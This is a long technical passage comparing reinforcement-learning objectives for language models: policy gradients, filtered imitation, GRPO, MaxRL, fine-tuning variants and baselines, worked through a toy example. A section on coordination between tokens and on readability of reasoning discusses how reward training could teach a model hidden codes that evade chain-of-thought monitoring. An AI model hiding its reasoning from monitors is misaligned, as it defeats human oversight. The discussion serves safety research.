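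The commenter who wanted to treat policy gradients and Q-learning alike had started from a simpler case, in which two routes lead to the same rewarding state and both methods need to see the second route before they can learn it. The five-state example changed his mind, but the person who proposed it was unsure how much it matters in complicated environments. The advantage comes from looking one step ahead, which may not scale.

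In text, the state includes every token so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. A solution that reaches a useful equation by method A and one that reaches it by method B are different strings, and even Q-learning could join them only if the network had learned to treat them as equivalent. Pretraining may teach the network to do this, because a good predictor should predict the same next step from the same equation, however it was reached. How well a language model can join different solutions therefore depends a great deal on which strings it has learned to treat as similar.

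### Coordination between earlier and later tokens

The same credit that favours B also favours any text that helps the model later in the response, whether or not a person would find it useful. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, considers this the big difference between next-token prediction and reinforcement learning. He says reward training gives a model opportunities to coordinate with itself. It could develop a private way of using words that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, or a plan that it no longer needs to spell out. Steganography, hiding a message in ordinary-looking text, is very hard when the writer and reader have had no chance to agree on a code. Repeated training on the model's own responses provides that chance, because the same network is both writer and reader.

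In the Fibonacci example from the discussion of myopia, teacher forcing removed the extra digits that one part of the model could have used to help the next. If the second part instead received the first part's output, and the reward depended only on the final answer, responses with the extra digits would be correct more often, so the policy gradient would make those digits more likely.

Roger expects reasoning from a purely predictive model to be easier to follow. Such a model has never practiced writing notes for its own use, so the most useful notes it can write are the kind people write for each other. For the same reason, he thinks sampling several responses from such a model and keeping the best one is safer than reward training, provided nobody trains on the result.

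Critics replied that people may not understand how even a predictive model uses text. Worked examples in a prompt can improve a model's performance even when their reasoning is bad and their answers are wrong, and a model still does better with the answers shuffled among the examples than with no examples. From a wrong answer, a model can still infer what sort of question it is facing and what form the answer should take. Roger responded that these results concern what a model can use when reading. He had not seen a model write absurd reasoning that helped it, and he wouldn't expect one to learn how without reward training. The distinction is fair, but his claim about reward training remains a prediction about what the incentive would produce.

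### Does the reasoning stay readable?

Many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In RLVR, the reward usually depends only on the answer, so the reward itself does not keep the reasoning in ordinary language. By 2025 and 2026, the chains of thought of models with heavy reward training had come to omit filler words and use odd phrasing in places, but people could still follow most of them.

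Developers often penalise length, which may explain the clipped style, since a penalty would encourage a model to pack more into each token. If so, the entropy of the text should rise during training, because denser text is harder to predict. No such rise appeared in an informal experiment, which is weak evidence that clipped sentences don't necessarily pack more into each token.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, sees the readability of the models' reasoning as a clue to how much reward training has changed them. Reasoning that reward had shaped from scratch could look like random tokens, but actual models' reasoning looks like slightly odd human writing, so he infers that imitation still accounts for most of it. A critic objected that text can remain readable while the words shift in meaning, leave out important steps or fail to reflect what caused the answer. Familiar words can also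 express new concepts, as when a mathematician writes down a new idea. Byrnes agreed that a model with readable reasoning can have some new internal concepts, and said he was ruling out only a total transformation.

His point holds for that modest claim. It is less reassuring for anyone who hopes to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because a code of the kind Roger describes could affect only a few important words.

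### How much information a score carries

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more quantitative argument that reward training changes a model less than the compute it uses would suggest. His paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model could learn from a token of text with how much it could learn from a scored response. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model could learn at most that much from each token. Once a model has learned how common each token is, about 11 bits are left to learn, and once it also uses the context, about 3 bits are left for most of pretraining.

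A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most 1 bit for the entire response, and only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits on average. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a rough length for a reasoning response, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, he guessed a million tokens. Overall, he estimated that the move to reinforcement learning had cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

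The A/B example shows one weakness in the comparison. A passage of text carries more bits on average than the reward for a sampled response (1.62 against 0.98), but only the reward still changes the model. The base model already matches the frequencies in the text, so the 1.62 bits are irreducible variation between writers, and the expected update from them is zero.

Ord warns that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less than that from either source. Partial credit could raise the amount of information in a reward. Some bits are also worth more than others, since the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters less than whether the model completed its task. He suspects that the main drawback of reward training is that it improves a narrower range of abilities. Pretraining improved models at thousands of tasks nobody was targeting, while DeepMind's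 reinforcement learning agents became superhuman at individual games but transferred little of that skill between them.

Millidge once accepted this reasoning but found that it didn't fit the results. Reward training can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of steps, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten, whereas ten steps of pretraining achieve practically nothing. Training on the model's own successful responses with the next-token loss gives a signal at every token, so judging by the number of bits, it should easily beat the policy gradient, but he reports that it usually does worse.

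His explanation is that a reward contains few bits, but all of them concern the task. Next-token prediction provides many more bits, about everything, and most of them act as noise for any one task. He calls the essay speculative, and his claim that the reward is "all signal" needs the qualification in his footnote, because a policy gradient estimate can also be very noisy. That noise comes from sampling and crude credit assignment, and developers can reduce it by sampling more responses, whereas more samples won't make the next-token loss measure success at the task.

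A similar puzzle arises in RLHF. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, points out that passing human preference data through a reward model can only lose information. Training the policy directly on the preferences ought to work at least as well, yet the strongest results come from training a reward model first. Evidently, training methods can't be ranked only by how much information they preserve.

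Millidge thinks the shortage of bits still limits reward training. It works when the required change is small, but it could not teach a model language from scratch. If the base model never succeeds at a task, every response gets the same reward, and the model has nothing to learn from. Before reward training, developers therefore use mid-training, which applies the next-token loss to text that resembles the target behaviour, so that the model is likely to succeed at least sometimes.

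### How much of the ability comes from imitation?

In July 2026, Byrnes used these estimates to argue more broadly that language models still get their capabilities mostly from imitation. He estimated that if half of all training compute went to RLVR, it might supply 0.01% of the information. He compared this contribution to an elephant next to Mount Everest, though he doesn't deny that it is valuable.

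One way to make the claim precise is to measure how much each stage raises the probability of success. In Byrnes's invented example, imitation raises it from practically nothing to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it from 0.1% to 90%. In base-2 logarithms, imitation contributes 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10. The A/B example is similar. A model that picked two tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write A1 or B1 about once in 1.25 billion attempts. Getting from there to 0.58 takes 29 bits. Getting from 0.58 to 1 takes less than 1 bit, but only that last step distinguishes a system that is always right from one that copies people's success rate.

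Byrnes also draws on research into the internal workings of trained networks. He interprets it as suggesting that reward training mostly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, such as backtracking or questioning an assumption. Small improvements add up over a long task. If a solution needs 20 correct steps in a row and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Byrnes would say the model had become reliable at old abilities, though it would seem to have acquired a new one to someone who tested only the finished solutions. He concedes that his evidence comes mainly from older, openly available models, and he does not rule out that longer reward training could produce new methods.

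One objection from his critics was that the amount of information doesn't determine how much the weights change. Every token in a successful response produces a gradient, much as it would in next-token prediction, so a single bit of reward can change the weights a lot. Millidge makes the related point that a small change to a large model's weights can greatly change its behaviour.

Another critic thought that the count gives the wrong weight to what matters for safety. Pretraining teaches a model many facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for, while a goal or a general way of reasoning might take very few bits to specify and still affect everything the model does. Byrnes answered that pretraining shapes goals as well. A base model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and the same prediction becomes an action once the model can use tools. Both points seem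 right, and together they mean that we can't infer from reward training's tiny share of the information that it has a tiny effect on what a model pursues.

A third reader asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their compute on such an inefficient method. Others replied that pretraining has reached diminishing returns, and that writing a program to check an answer takes much less human work than writing out the solution. Once a model has learned a skill from rewards, developers can also pass it on more efficiently by collecting the model's successful responses and training another model to predict them, using the next-token loss instead of rewards.

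## Imitating only the good responses

Developers can also train a model on its own correct answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining. In this procedure, called filtered imitation, the model answers many prompts, and developers discard the answers that fail a check for correctness and train the model to predict the rest.

### One round of filtering

A round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
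2. Check every response.
3. Discard the ones that fail.
4. Train the model on the rest with the next-token loss, as if people had written them.

The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. Researchers also call this method rejection sampling fine-tuning. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner; Zelikman et al., 2022) applies the same loop to reasoning, so the model learns to predict its own reasoning steps as well as the answer.

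In the A/B example, 1,000 responses from the base model include 400 copies of A1 and 180 of B1, and the filter keeps these 580. A model that fitted them exactly would always end in 1, the correct answer, and would begin with A 69% of the time, down from 80% in the base model. The filter does not depend on the first token, but A becomes less common because half of the responses that begin with A fail, compared with a tenth of those that begin with B. The new probabilities are exactly the base model's probabilities given that the response ends in 1, which is why filtered imitation matters to the debate over the conditioning hypothesis.

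At the start of the round, the expected updates are closely related to the policy gradient:

| Logit | Update from next-token loss on kept responses | Update from reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.110 | −0.064 |
| 1 after A | +0.345 | +0.200 |
| 1 after B | +0.031 | +0.018 |

Each number in the middle column is the number to its right divided by 0.58, the model's success rate. Both methods add up the same terms, one for each correct response, but the policy gradient divides the total by the number of responses sampled, while filtered imitation divides it by the number kept. For a single prompt, the two therefore differ only in step size.

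The match is exact only while the model being trained is the one that generated the responses. If the program makes many updates on the same 580 responses, the push towards B fades and stops when A reaches 69%. A policy gradient program would draw new samples after each update.

### Why repeat it?

A second round would change nothing in the A/B example, because a model that had fitted the kept responses would produce no failures to discard. More rounds help when the model can't learn to avoid a particular kind of failure.

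*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) builds such a case from the parity problem, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training sequences gave the answer immediately, while others worked through the string one bit at a time. Transformers soon learned the long method. The short method requires the whole calculation in a single prediction, which is very hard to learn, so the models' short answers remained guesses, right half the time.

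The filter then keeps every long response and half of the short ones, which doubles the odds of a long response in each round. If 10% of responses are long at first, the share rises to 18%, 31% and 47% over three rounds. Similarly, the odds of B in the A/B example rise by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in the first round.

Tsilivis and colleagues proved the doubling for a simplified linear model and found similar behaviour in transformers. With strings of 50 bits and long solutions in a quarter of the data, a model trained only on next-token prediction did no better than guessing, even after about ten million sequences. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% with a tiny fraction as many sequences. These scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. With sampling instead, the pretrained model already wrote a long, correct solution about a quarter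 of the time. The reward stage made an existing method dominant, although the greedy scores make the ability look new.

STaR became unstable when it sampled at a high temperature (which makes unlikely tokens more common) and filtered responses only by their final answer. Tsilivis and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a penalty for failed responses.

### How much does a hard prompt count?

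Dividing by the success rate matters more when training covers many prompts, because each prompt has its own rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out the consequences for rewards of 1 or 0. Let p be the model's probability of answering a particular prompt correctly. The plain policy gradient raises the average of p over the prompts. Filtered imitation, with fresh samples for every update, raises the average of log p:

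∇log p = ∇p / p = Σ_{correct y} (P(y) / p) ∇log P(y).

P(y)/p is the probability of response y among the correct ones, so the right-hand side is the average update from a correct response. A program can estimate this average without bias by sampling until it has a fixed number of correct responses.

GRPO approximately maximizes a third function, 2 arcsin √p, when the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The standard deviation of this reward is √(p(1 − p)), and dividing ∇p by it gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. The result is approximate because real implementations estimate the average and standard deviation from small groups and add a small constant to the denominator.

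The derivative of each function gives the weight on ∇p:

| Method | Function it raises | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered imitation | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | arcsin √p | about 5 | 1 | about 5 |

The table leaves out GRPO's factor of 2, which has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. The A/B prompt, with p = 0.58, gets weights of 1, 1.72 and 1.01.

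The weight of 100 multiplies a ∇p that is small when success is rare. Suppose that a single logit separates success from failure on each prompt. The derivative of p with respect to that logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. The plain policy gradient is therefore about 25 times smaller on the hard prompt than on the medium one. GRPO reduces the gap to a factor of five, and filtered imitation reverses it, making the gradient about twice as large on the hard prompt.

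With a fixed number of samples, the weight can't reach 100. If the program draws 16 responses and skips the prompt when none is correct, it will skip a prompt with p = 0.01 about 85% of the time. The average weight on that prompt is then (1 − 0.99¹⁶)/0.01, or about 15.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. The functions all increase with p, so for a single prompt they define the same problem, and a model flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly would maximise them all. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard classification losses, where the better one varies by task.

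### Treating success as a likelihood

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue that log p is the better objective. When only one answer is correct, p is the probability that the model gives that answer, averaged over all the working it might write first. Maximising log p is then ordinary maximum likelihood, the principle behind the next-token loss. In the A/B example, the loss on the answer 1 is −log 0.58 = 0.545 when the choice between A and B is hidden. Davis and Recht had been reluctant to call log p a likelihood when several responses are correct. That difficulty disappears for problems with only one right answer if the likelihood refers to the answer rather than the whole response.

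Tajwar and colleagues then expand the logarithm:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

The chance that k independent responses all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass@k is 1 minus that. Since −log p is the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k over all k ≥ 1, the gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half that of pass@2, a third that of pass@3 and so on. The plain policy gradient keeps only the pass@1 term. For the A/B prompt, the k = 1 term contributes 0.42 of the 0.545 total in −log p. For a prompt with p = 0.01, it contributes only 0.99 of 4.61, so the plain policy gradient omits most of the objective.

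If a program draws N responses and averages the updates from the correct ones, the expected update matches the first N terms exactly. Drawing more samples therefore brings the objective closer to log p, whereas in the plain policy gradient it only reduces noise. Filtered imitation uses the same average. MaxRL, the practical version, also subtracts the average update over all the responses, which gives failures a small negative weight.

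Tajwar and colleagues first tested the method on image classification, where a program can compute the exact likelihood. With enough samples, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training, while the plain policy gradient made almost no progress when it started from a low success rate. They then trained a small transformer on a million mazes and compared MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a policy gradient method whose baseline is the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. It did worse with 128 samples per maze than MaxRL did with 4.

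On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. With 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models and about 50,000 mathematics prompts, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-answer accuracy on four benchmarks. It also needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to find a correct answer, given a perfect checker.

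These results suggest that the choice of function matters. A model that could solve every problem would reach the same result with any of the functions, but a limited model with limited samples may never reach it. The evidence still covers only small models and comes from the work that proposed the method.

### Partial credit

Many tasks have graded rewards, such as how much faster a program runs after a rewrite. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended MaxRL to these tasks in September 2026. For a reward between 0 and 1, they turn every threshold τ into a pass-or-fail test and maximise

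∫₀¹ log P(reward > τ) dτ.

Without the logarithm, the integral would be the ordinary expected reward. The logarithm gives more weight to reward levels the model rarely reaches. This objective combines the expected best reward among k samples for every k, just as log p combines pass@k for every k.

To estimate the gradient, the program divides the credit at each threshold equally among the responses that score above it. Suppose three responses score 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The program divides the credit for thresholds up to 0.2 among all three, divides the credit from 0.2 to 0.5 between the better two, and gives the credit above 0.5 to the best one. The three responses receive totals of 0.07, 0.22 and 0.72. If credit were proportional to reward, the best response would receive 59% of the total instead of 72%.

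In maze tests, the new method (TailRL) did about as well as GRPO and RLOO when the starting model often found a shortest path. TailRL also improved models with starting success rates as low as 0.01%, where the other two methods failed to do so reliably. On a task that required clicking the right part of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar accuracy with one attempt, but TailRL matched RLOO's 1,024-attempt result with only 8 attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 on a 7-billion-parameter one.

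The clearest difference came from the task of making C++ programs faster. The reward for a correct rewrite was its speedup, so copying the input scored 1, and an incorrect rewrite scored 0. At the start, 74.4% of the model's rewrites were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. With GRPO and RLOO, the model soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of its outputs were then correct, but its average reward stayed just below 1. With TailRL, the model made more mistakes but reached an average reward of 2.92.

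GRPO and RLOO therefore did badly on average reward, which RLOO targets directly. Copying was a local optimum, meaning that small changes to it usually lowered the reward, and the policies became too uniform to find the better rewrites. The comparison shows that a training method can fail to maximise its own objective, so we can't infer everything about a trained model from the reward it was meant to maximise.

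### Demonstrations as a policy gradient

The comparison also works in the other direction, because supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations can be written as a policy gradient. If y* is the demonstration, then

∇log P(y*) = E[ (1{y = y*} / P(y)) ∇log P(y) ],

where E is an average over responses sampled from the model, and 1{y = y*} is 1 if the response matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. The model writes the demonstration with probability P(y*), and dividing by P(y) cancels that factor. In policy gradient terms, an exact match earns 1 divided by its probability, and everything else earns nothing.

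In the A/B example, consider a demonstration that begins with B. The model samples B with probability 0.2, so the implied reward is 1/0.2 = 5. The expected push on B's logit is 0.2 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.8, the same as from the ordinary next-token loss. The reward of 5 is also the 1/p weight in filtered imitation when the demonstration is the only correct response. As Davis and Recht point out, a program could do supervised learning by sampling until the model writes the demonstration and then training on it, though this would take an extremely long time.

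Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, consider the division by probability a defect. It gives very large rewards when the model assigns a demonstration low probability, and they say this makes training unstable and encourages overfitting. Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, which makes the implied reward 1.

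In the A/B example, a passage that begins with A now pushes A's logit up by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and one that begins with B pushes it down by the same amount. Passages that begin with A are four times as common, so the average push is 0.8 × 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.16 = +0.096. The push stays positive until the model always chooses A. Pretraining stops at the frequencies in the text because it divides by the probability. Without that division, the model learns to favour the most common option.

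That may be useful for mathematics, where one good method is enough. Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on 100,000 worked solutions, and 31.6% after DFT on the same solutions. But on a set of factual questions, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. The model assigns a low probability to facts it hasn't learned, so DFT gives them little weight.

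The theory doesn't fully explain the gain. Its derivation concerns the probability of a whole response, but weighting whole responses that way produced extremely small weights and an average score of 15.8%, no better than before training. Only the token-by-token version worked well. The tests also sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, so a more concentrated distribution might have raised the scores just by producing fewer unlikely tokens.

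Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, changed the implied reward during pretraining instead. They trained models with up to 20 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In one version, they increased the reward for the correct token beyond 1/p, which made the models' predictions more concentrated. These models' final loss on text was about the same as usual, but they did better after reinforcement learning. DFT cancels the extra weight on unlikely tokens and this method increases it, yet both concentrate the model's predictions. Concentration is therefore a more plausible common cause of the gains than either change in weighting.

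### Rewarding a correct prediction

Researchers can also base the reward on the next token. In reinforcement pre-training, which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced, the model reads part of a document, writes out its reasoning and predicts what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the text and 0 if it doesn't.

The target is the same as in pretraining, but the objective is different. A reward for being right favours the single most likely token, while the next-token loss favours an accurate probability for every token. In the A/B example, without any reasoning, predicting A would earn 0.8 on average and predicting B would earn 0.2. The model's overall average would be 0.68, so the expected update on A's logit would be 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.68) = 0.096. This is the same update as in DFT, and again the model ends up always choosing A.

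The document is fixed, so the prediction still can't affect the text that follows. But the model's reasoning does affect the prediction, and the reward reinforces reasoning that leads to a correct one, so the objective gives credit for the consequences of the reasoning.

Dong and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and text from 4,428 competition mathematics problems, focusing on tokens that were hard to predict. Before this training, the model picked the right token 41.6% of the time on their easiest test set when it predicted directly, but only 3.3% of the time when it reasoned first. After training, its accuracy when reasoning first rose to 45.1%. Its score on a separate set of problems to solve rose from 51.2 to 56.3. Further training with the ordinary next-token loss on the same text cut that score to 10.7, and reinforcement learning on problems then raised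 it only to 13.0. The text contained worked solutions but not the long reasoning this model normally writes before answering, so training the model to imitate the text may have suppressed reasoning it needed to solve the problems.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, reward the model for predicting a whole sentence, and another model judges whether the prediction matches the original in meaning. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 31.3% to 39.4% on graduate-level science questions. They had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions before measuring the 31.3%, because the method needs a model that can follow the task.

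### The model's own samples or someone else's

Many comparisons find that supervised fine-tuning on outside data generalises less well than reinforcement learning. In an influential study of text and visual tasks, Chu and colleagues concluded, in short, that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. They also found that the model first needed some supervised fine-tuning to stabilise its output format. Citing Chu and colleagues and Shenfeld and colleagues, Li and colleagues give a common explanation, which is that training a model on its own samples keeps it close to its original behaviour.

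In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an early draft, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) followed this process over time using a card game from Chu and colleagues. The model has to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the harder test.

| Model | Best during fine-tuning | End of fine-tuning | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
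| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

Performance under the original rules kept improving while performance under the changed rules fell. PPO then recovered most or all of the loss but didn't exceed the earlier peak, and it couldn't repair a model after too much fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. That is a reasonable reading of this experiment, but one card game with scores below 20% isn't enough evidence to extend it to reward training in general. Their comparison also changes both the source of the samples and their weights at once.

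The DFT experiments make it possible to separate those two factors. Besides outside solutions, Wu, Zhou and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 140,000 of its own correct answers, sampled once before training began. The average scores on the five benchmarks were:

| Loss | Outside solutions | Model's own correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token loss | 18.0% | 24.0% |
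| DFT | 31.6% | 35.4% |

Switching to the model's own answers added 4 to 6 points, and changing the weights added 11 to 14. The number of examples also differed between the columns, so the first gain may not come from the source alone. GRPO, which kept drawing new samples, scored 32.0%. For this model, an update rule that never used a negative weight or a fresh sample could compete with reinforcement learning.

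Forgetting also depends on how the model is updated, not only on where the data come from. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) kept the outside data the same and added a limit taken from PPO. Once a token's probability has risen more than 28% above its value under a recent version of the model, that token stops contributing to the update. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average mathematics score rose from 38.0 to 48.0 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 47.0 with the limit. On a test of following instructions, ordinary fine-tuning cut the score from 73.9 to 54.4, while fine-tuning with the limit cut it only to 73.0. Llama3.1-8B's score fell from 78.1 to 33.5 without the limit and to 69.8 with it.

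Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning gave almost no protection, at least at the one strength tested. Limiting each update also helped little when Zhu and colleagues did it only after a warm-up of ordinary fine-tuning, which left Qwen at 55.1. This suggests that the early, unrestricted updates caused most of the damage. Training on a model's own samples usually avoids such updates because the samples consist mostly of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, but limiting each update can give much of the same protection with text from another source.

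## What changes when below-average responses are pushed down

Filtered imitation discards failed responses, and the plain policy gradient multiplies them by a reward of 0, so neither uses them in the update. PPO and GRPO first subtract an average from the reward, which gives a failure a negative weight, so training on it makes it less likely. For right-or-wrong rewards and one exact step on fresh samples, learning from both failures and successes has the same objective as learning from successes alone. Any difference must therefore come from how real training departs from those conditions.

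### Baselines and advantages

The baseline is the average score expected for a prompt, and a response's advantage is its score minus the baseline. In the A/B example the baseline is 0.58, so the correct responses have an advantage of +0.42 and the wrong ones have −0.58.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected update. For any constant b,

E[(R(y) − b) ∇log P(y)] = ∇J − b Σ_y P(y) ∇log P(y).

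Since P(y) ∇log P(y) = ∇P(y), the last sum is the gradient of Σ_y P(y). Probabilities add up to 1, so that gradient is zero. Ronald Williams showed this in 1992, and *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives the short proof. The proof requires that the baseline not depend on which response the model wrote. It also requires that the responses come from the current model, because otherwise the weights in the sum are not P(y).

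The two versions agree in the example:

| Response | Probability | Push on A's logit | Contribution with raw rewards | Contribution with advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.40 | +0.2 | +0.080 | +0.0336 |
| A2 | 0.40 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.0464 |
| B1 | 0.18 | −0.8 | −0.144 | −0.0605 |
| B2 | 0.02 | −0.8 | 0 | +0.0093 |
| Total | 1.00 | | −0.064 | −0.064 |

A training program doesn't know the true average, so it has to estimate it. PPO uses a value model for this. GRPO samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and computes

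A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G).

If five of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct response gets an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one gets −1.29. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero.

A group's mean includes the response's own reward, which violates the first condition. Before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, this only scales the expected update by (G − 1)/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight. *GradAlign* (2026) proves that with right-or-wrong rewards, the division (the step behind the arcsine objective) multiplies each prompt's expected gradient by a positive number. GRPO's expected update for a single prompt therefore has the same direction as the plain policy gradient.

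### Two halves of one gradient

If p is the probability of a correct response, the terms P(y) ∇log P(y) for the correct responses add up to ∇p. The terms for all responses add up to zero, so those for the wrong responses add up to −∇p.

With advantages, each success has weight 1 − p and each failure has weight −p. The expected update therefore splits into

- (1 − p) ∇p from the successes, and
- −p × (−∇p) = p ∇p from the failures.

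The two halves point in the same direction and sum to ∇p, the plain policy gradient. In the table, A1 and B1 contribute −0.0269 of the −0.064 for A's logit, or 42%, and A2 and B2 contribute the other 58%. The split is the same for every other logit.

More generally, if a program gives successes a weight of a and failures a weight of −c, the expected update is (a + c) ∇p. Changing a or c changes the size of the expected update but not its direction. Training only on successes with weight 1 is equivalent to the policy gradient with a baseline of 0, and training only on failures with weight −1 is equivalent to using a baseline of 1.

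This makes it risky to judge the importance of failures by counting them. When success is rare, responses with negative advantages outnumber those with positive ones, which *HPO* (2026) describes as negative dominance. If p is 0.1, there are nine failures for every success, but each failure has a ninth of the weight of a success, and failures together supply only 10% of the expected update.

When training covers many prompts and the weights are advantages, dropping either the successes or the failures changes the objective. If p is the model's success rate on a prompt, the successes alone give (1 − p) ∇p, which puts more weight on prompts the model usually fails, while the failures alone give p ∇p, which puts more weight on prompts it usually gets right. With fixed weights of +1 and −1, this difference disappears because each half gives ∇p.

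### What one sample can do

The baseline matters in a real update, which uses only a handful of responses. Suppose the model writes A2, which is wrong and earns no reward. With raw rewards, the update is zero. With the baseline, the update lowers A's logit by 0.58 × 0.2 = 0.116 and raises the logit of B, the better opening, by the same amount. It also lowers the logit of 2 after A by 0.29 and raises the logit of 1, the right answer, by 0.29.

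The baseline also reduces noise. The push on A's logit from one sampled response has a mean of −0.064 either way, but its variance is 0.127 with raw rewards and 0.029 with advantages. Training with raw rewards therefore needs more than four times as many samples to estimate the update equally well. The variance for A's logit is lowest with a baseline of about 0.82, so the average reward isn't quite the best choice for reducing noise.

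In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that baselines affect more than variance, which for many years was researchers' entire explanation of them. When the baseline is low, most sampled choices have positive weights, so the update makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it just did. They call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most have negative weights, and the model tends to try something else.

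A variant of the A/B example shows how this can happen even when the responses are equally good. Suppose both openings always led to a correct answer and the model chose each half of the time. With a baseline of 0, a response that begins with A raises A's logit by 0.5 and lowers B's by 0.5. This makes the model more likely to write A again, which would raise A's logit further. The expected update is still zero, because a B would have had the opposite effect, but a chance run of one opening can make the policy strongly favour it. With a baseline of 1, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

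Chung and colleagues tested how the baseline affects learning in a problem with three choices, whose rewards were 1, 0.7 and 0. They raised or lowered the minimum-variance baseline by one half, which gives gradients of equal variance. Some runs with the lower baseline settled on the choice with a reward of 0.7, while all 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best choice. In a problem with two choices, whose rewards were 1 and 0, they used a baseline of −1, so that even the bad choice had a positive weight. Between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the bad choice, depending on the step size.

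Those runs used the natural policy gradient, which divides each update by the probability of the sampled choice and so exaggerates the effect. Chung and colleagues saw similar behaviour with the ordinary policy gradient, but their proofs of failure apply only to the natural one. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, with the average reward as the baseline and suitable step sizes, the natural policy gradient reaches the best choice with probability 1. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive, not by reducing their variance, which is unbounded with or without it.

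### Where the removed probability goes

When a failed response with weight −1 contains token k, the logit of k changes by −(1 − p_k). The logit of every other token j changes by +p_j, so of these, the tokens that were already likely gain the most.

The A/B example does not show this because each choice is between two tokens, so all the probability that one loses goes to the other. The effect appears when the four responses are treated as a single choice with four logits. Pushing down A2 once changes its logit by −0.60 and those of A1, B1 and B2 by +0.40, +0.18 and +0.02. A1 rises from 0.40 to 0.57 and B1 from 0.18 to 0.20, while B2 falls slightly below 0.02. The penalty does not depend on which alternatives are correct. It works well here because the most likely alternative to A2 is a correct answer.

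Positive weight on one response also pushes the others down. *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) describes this as a "probability tax" on the incorrect responses, but it also lowers the other correct ones. Reinforcing A1 lowers B1's logit by 0.18, whereas penalising A2 raises it by 0.18.

A below-average response can also share tokens with better ones. In the original two-step version, a B2 response has an advantage of −0.58, so it lowers the logit of B by 0.464, although B is the better opening. On average this does no harm, because the model writes nine B1 responses for every B2, and each raises that logit by 0.336. But a small batch may contain a B2 response and no B1 responses. *ResRL* (2026) argues that extra weight on failures makes this problem worse, and proposes penalising only the part of a failed response's internal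 representation that correct responses don't share.

### Why real training breaks the equality

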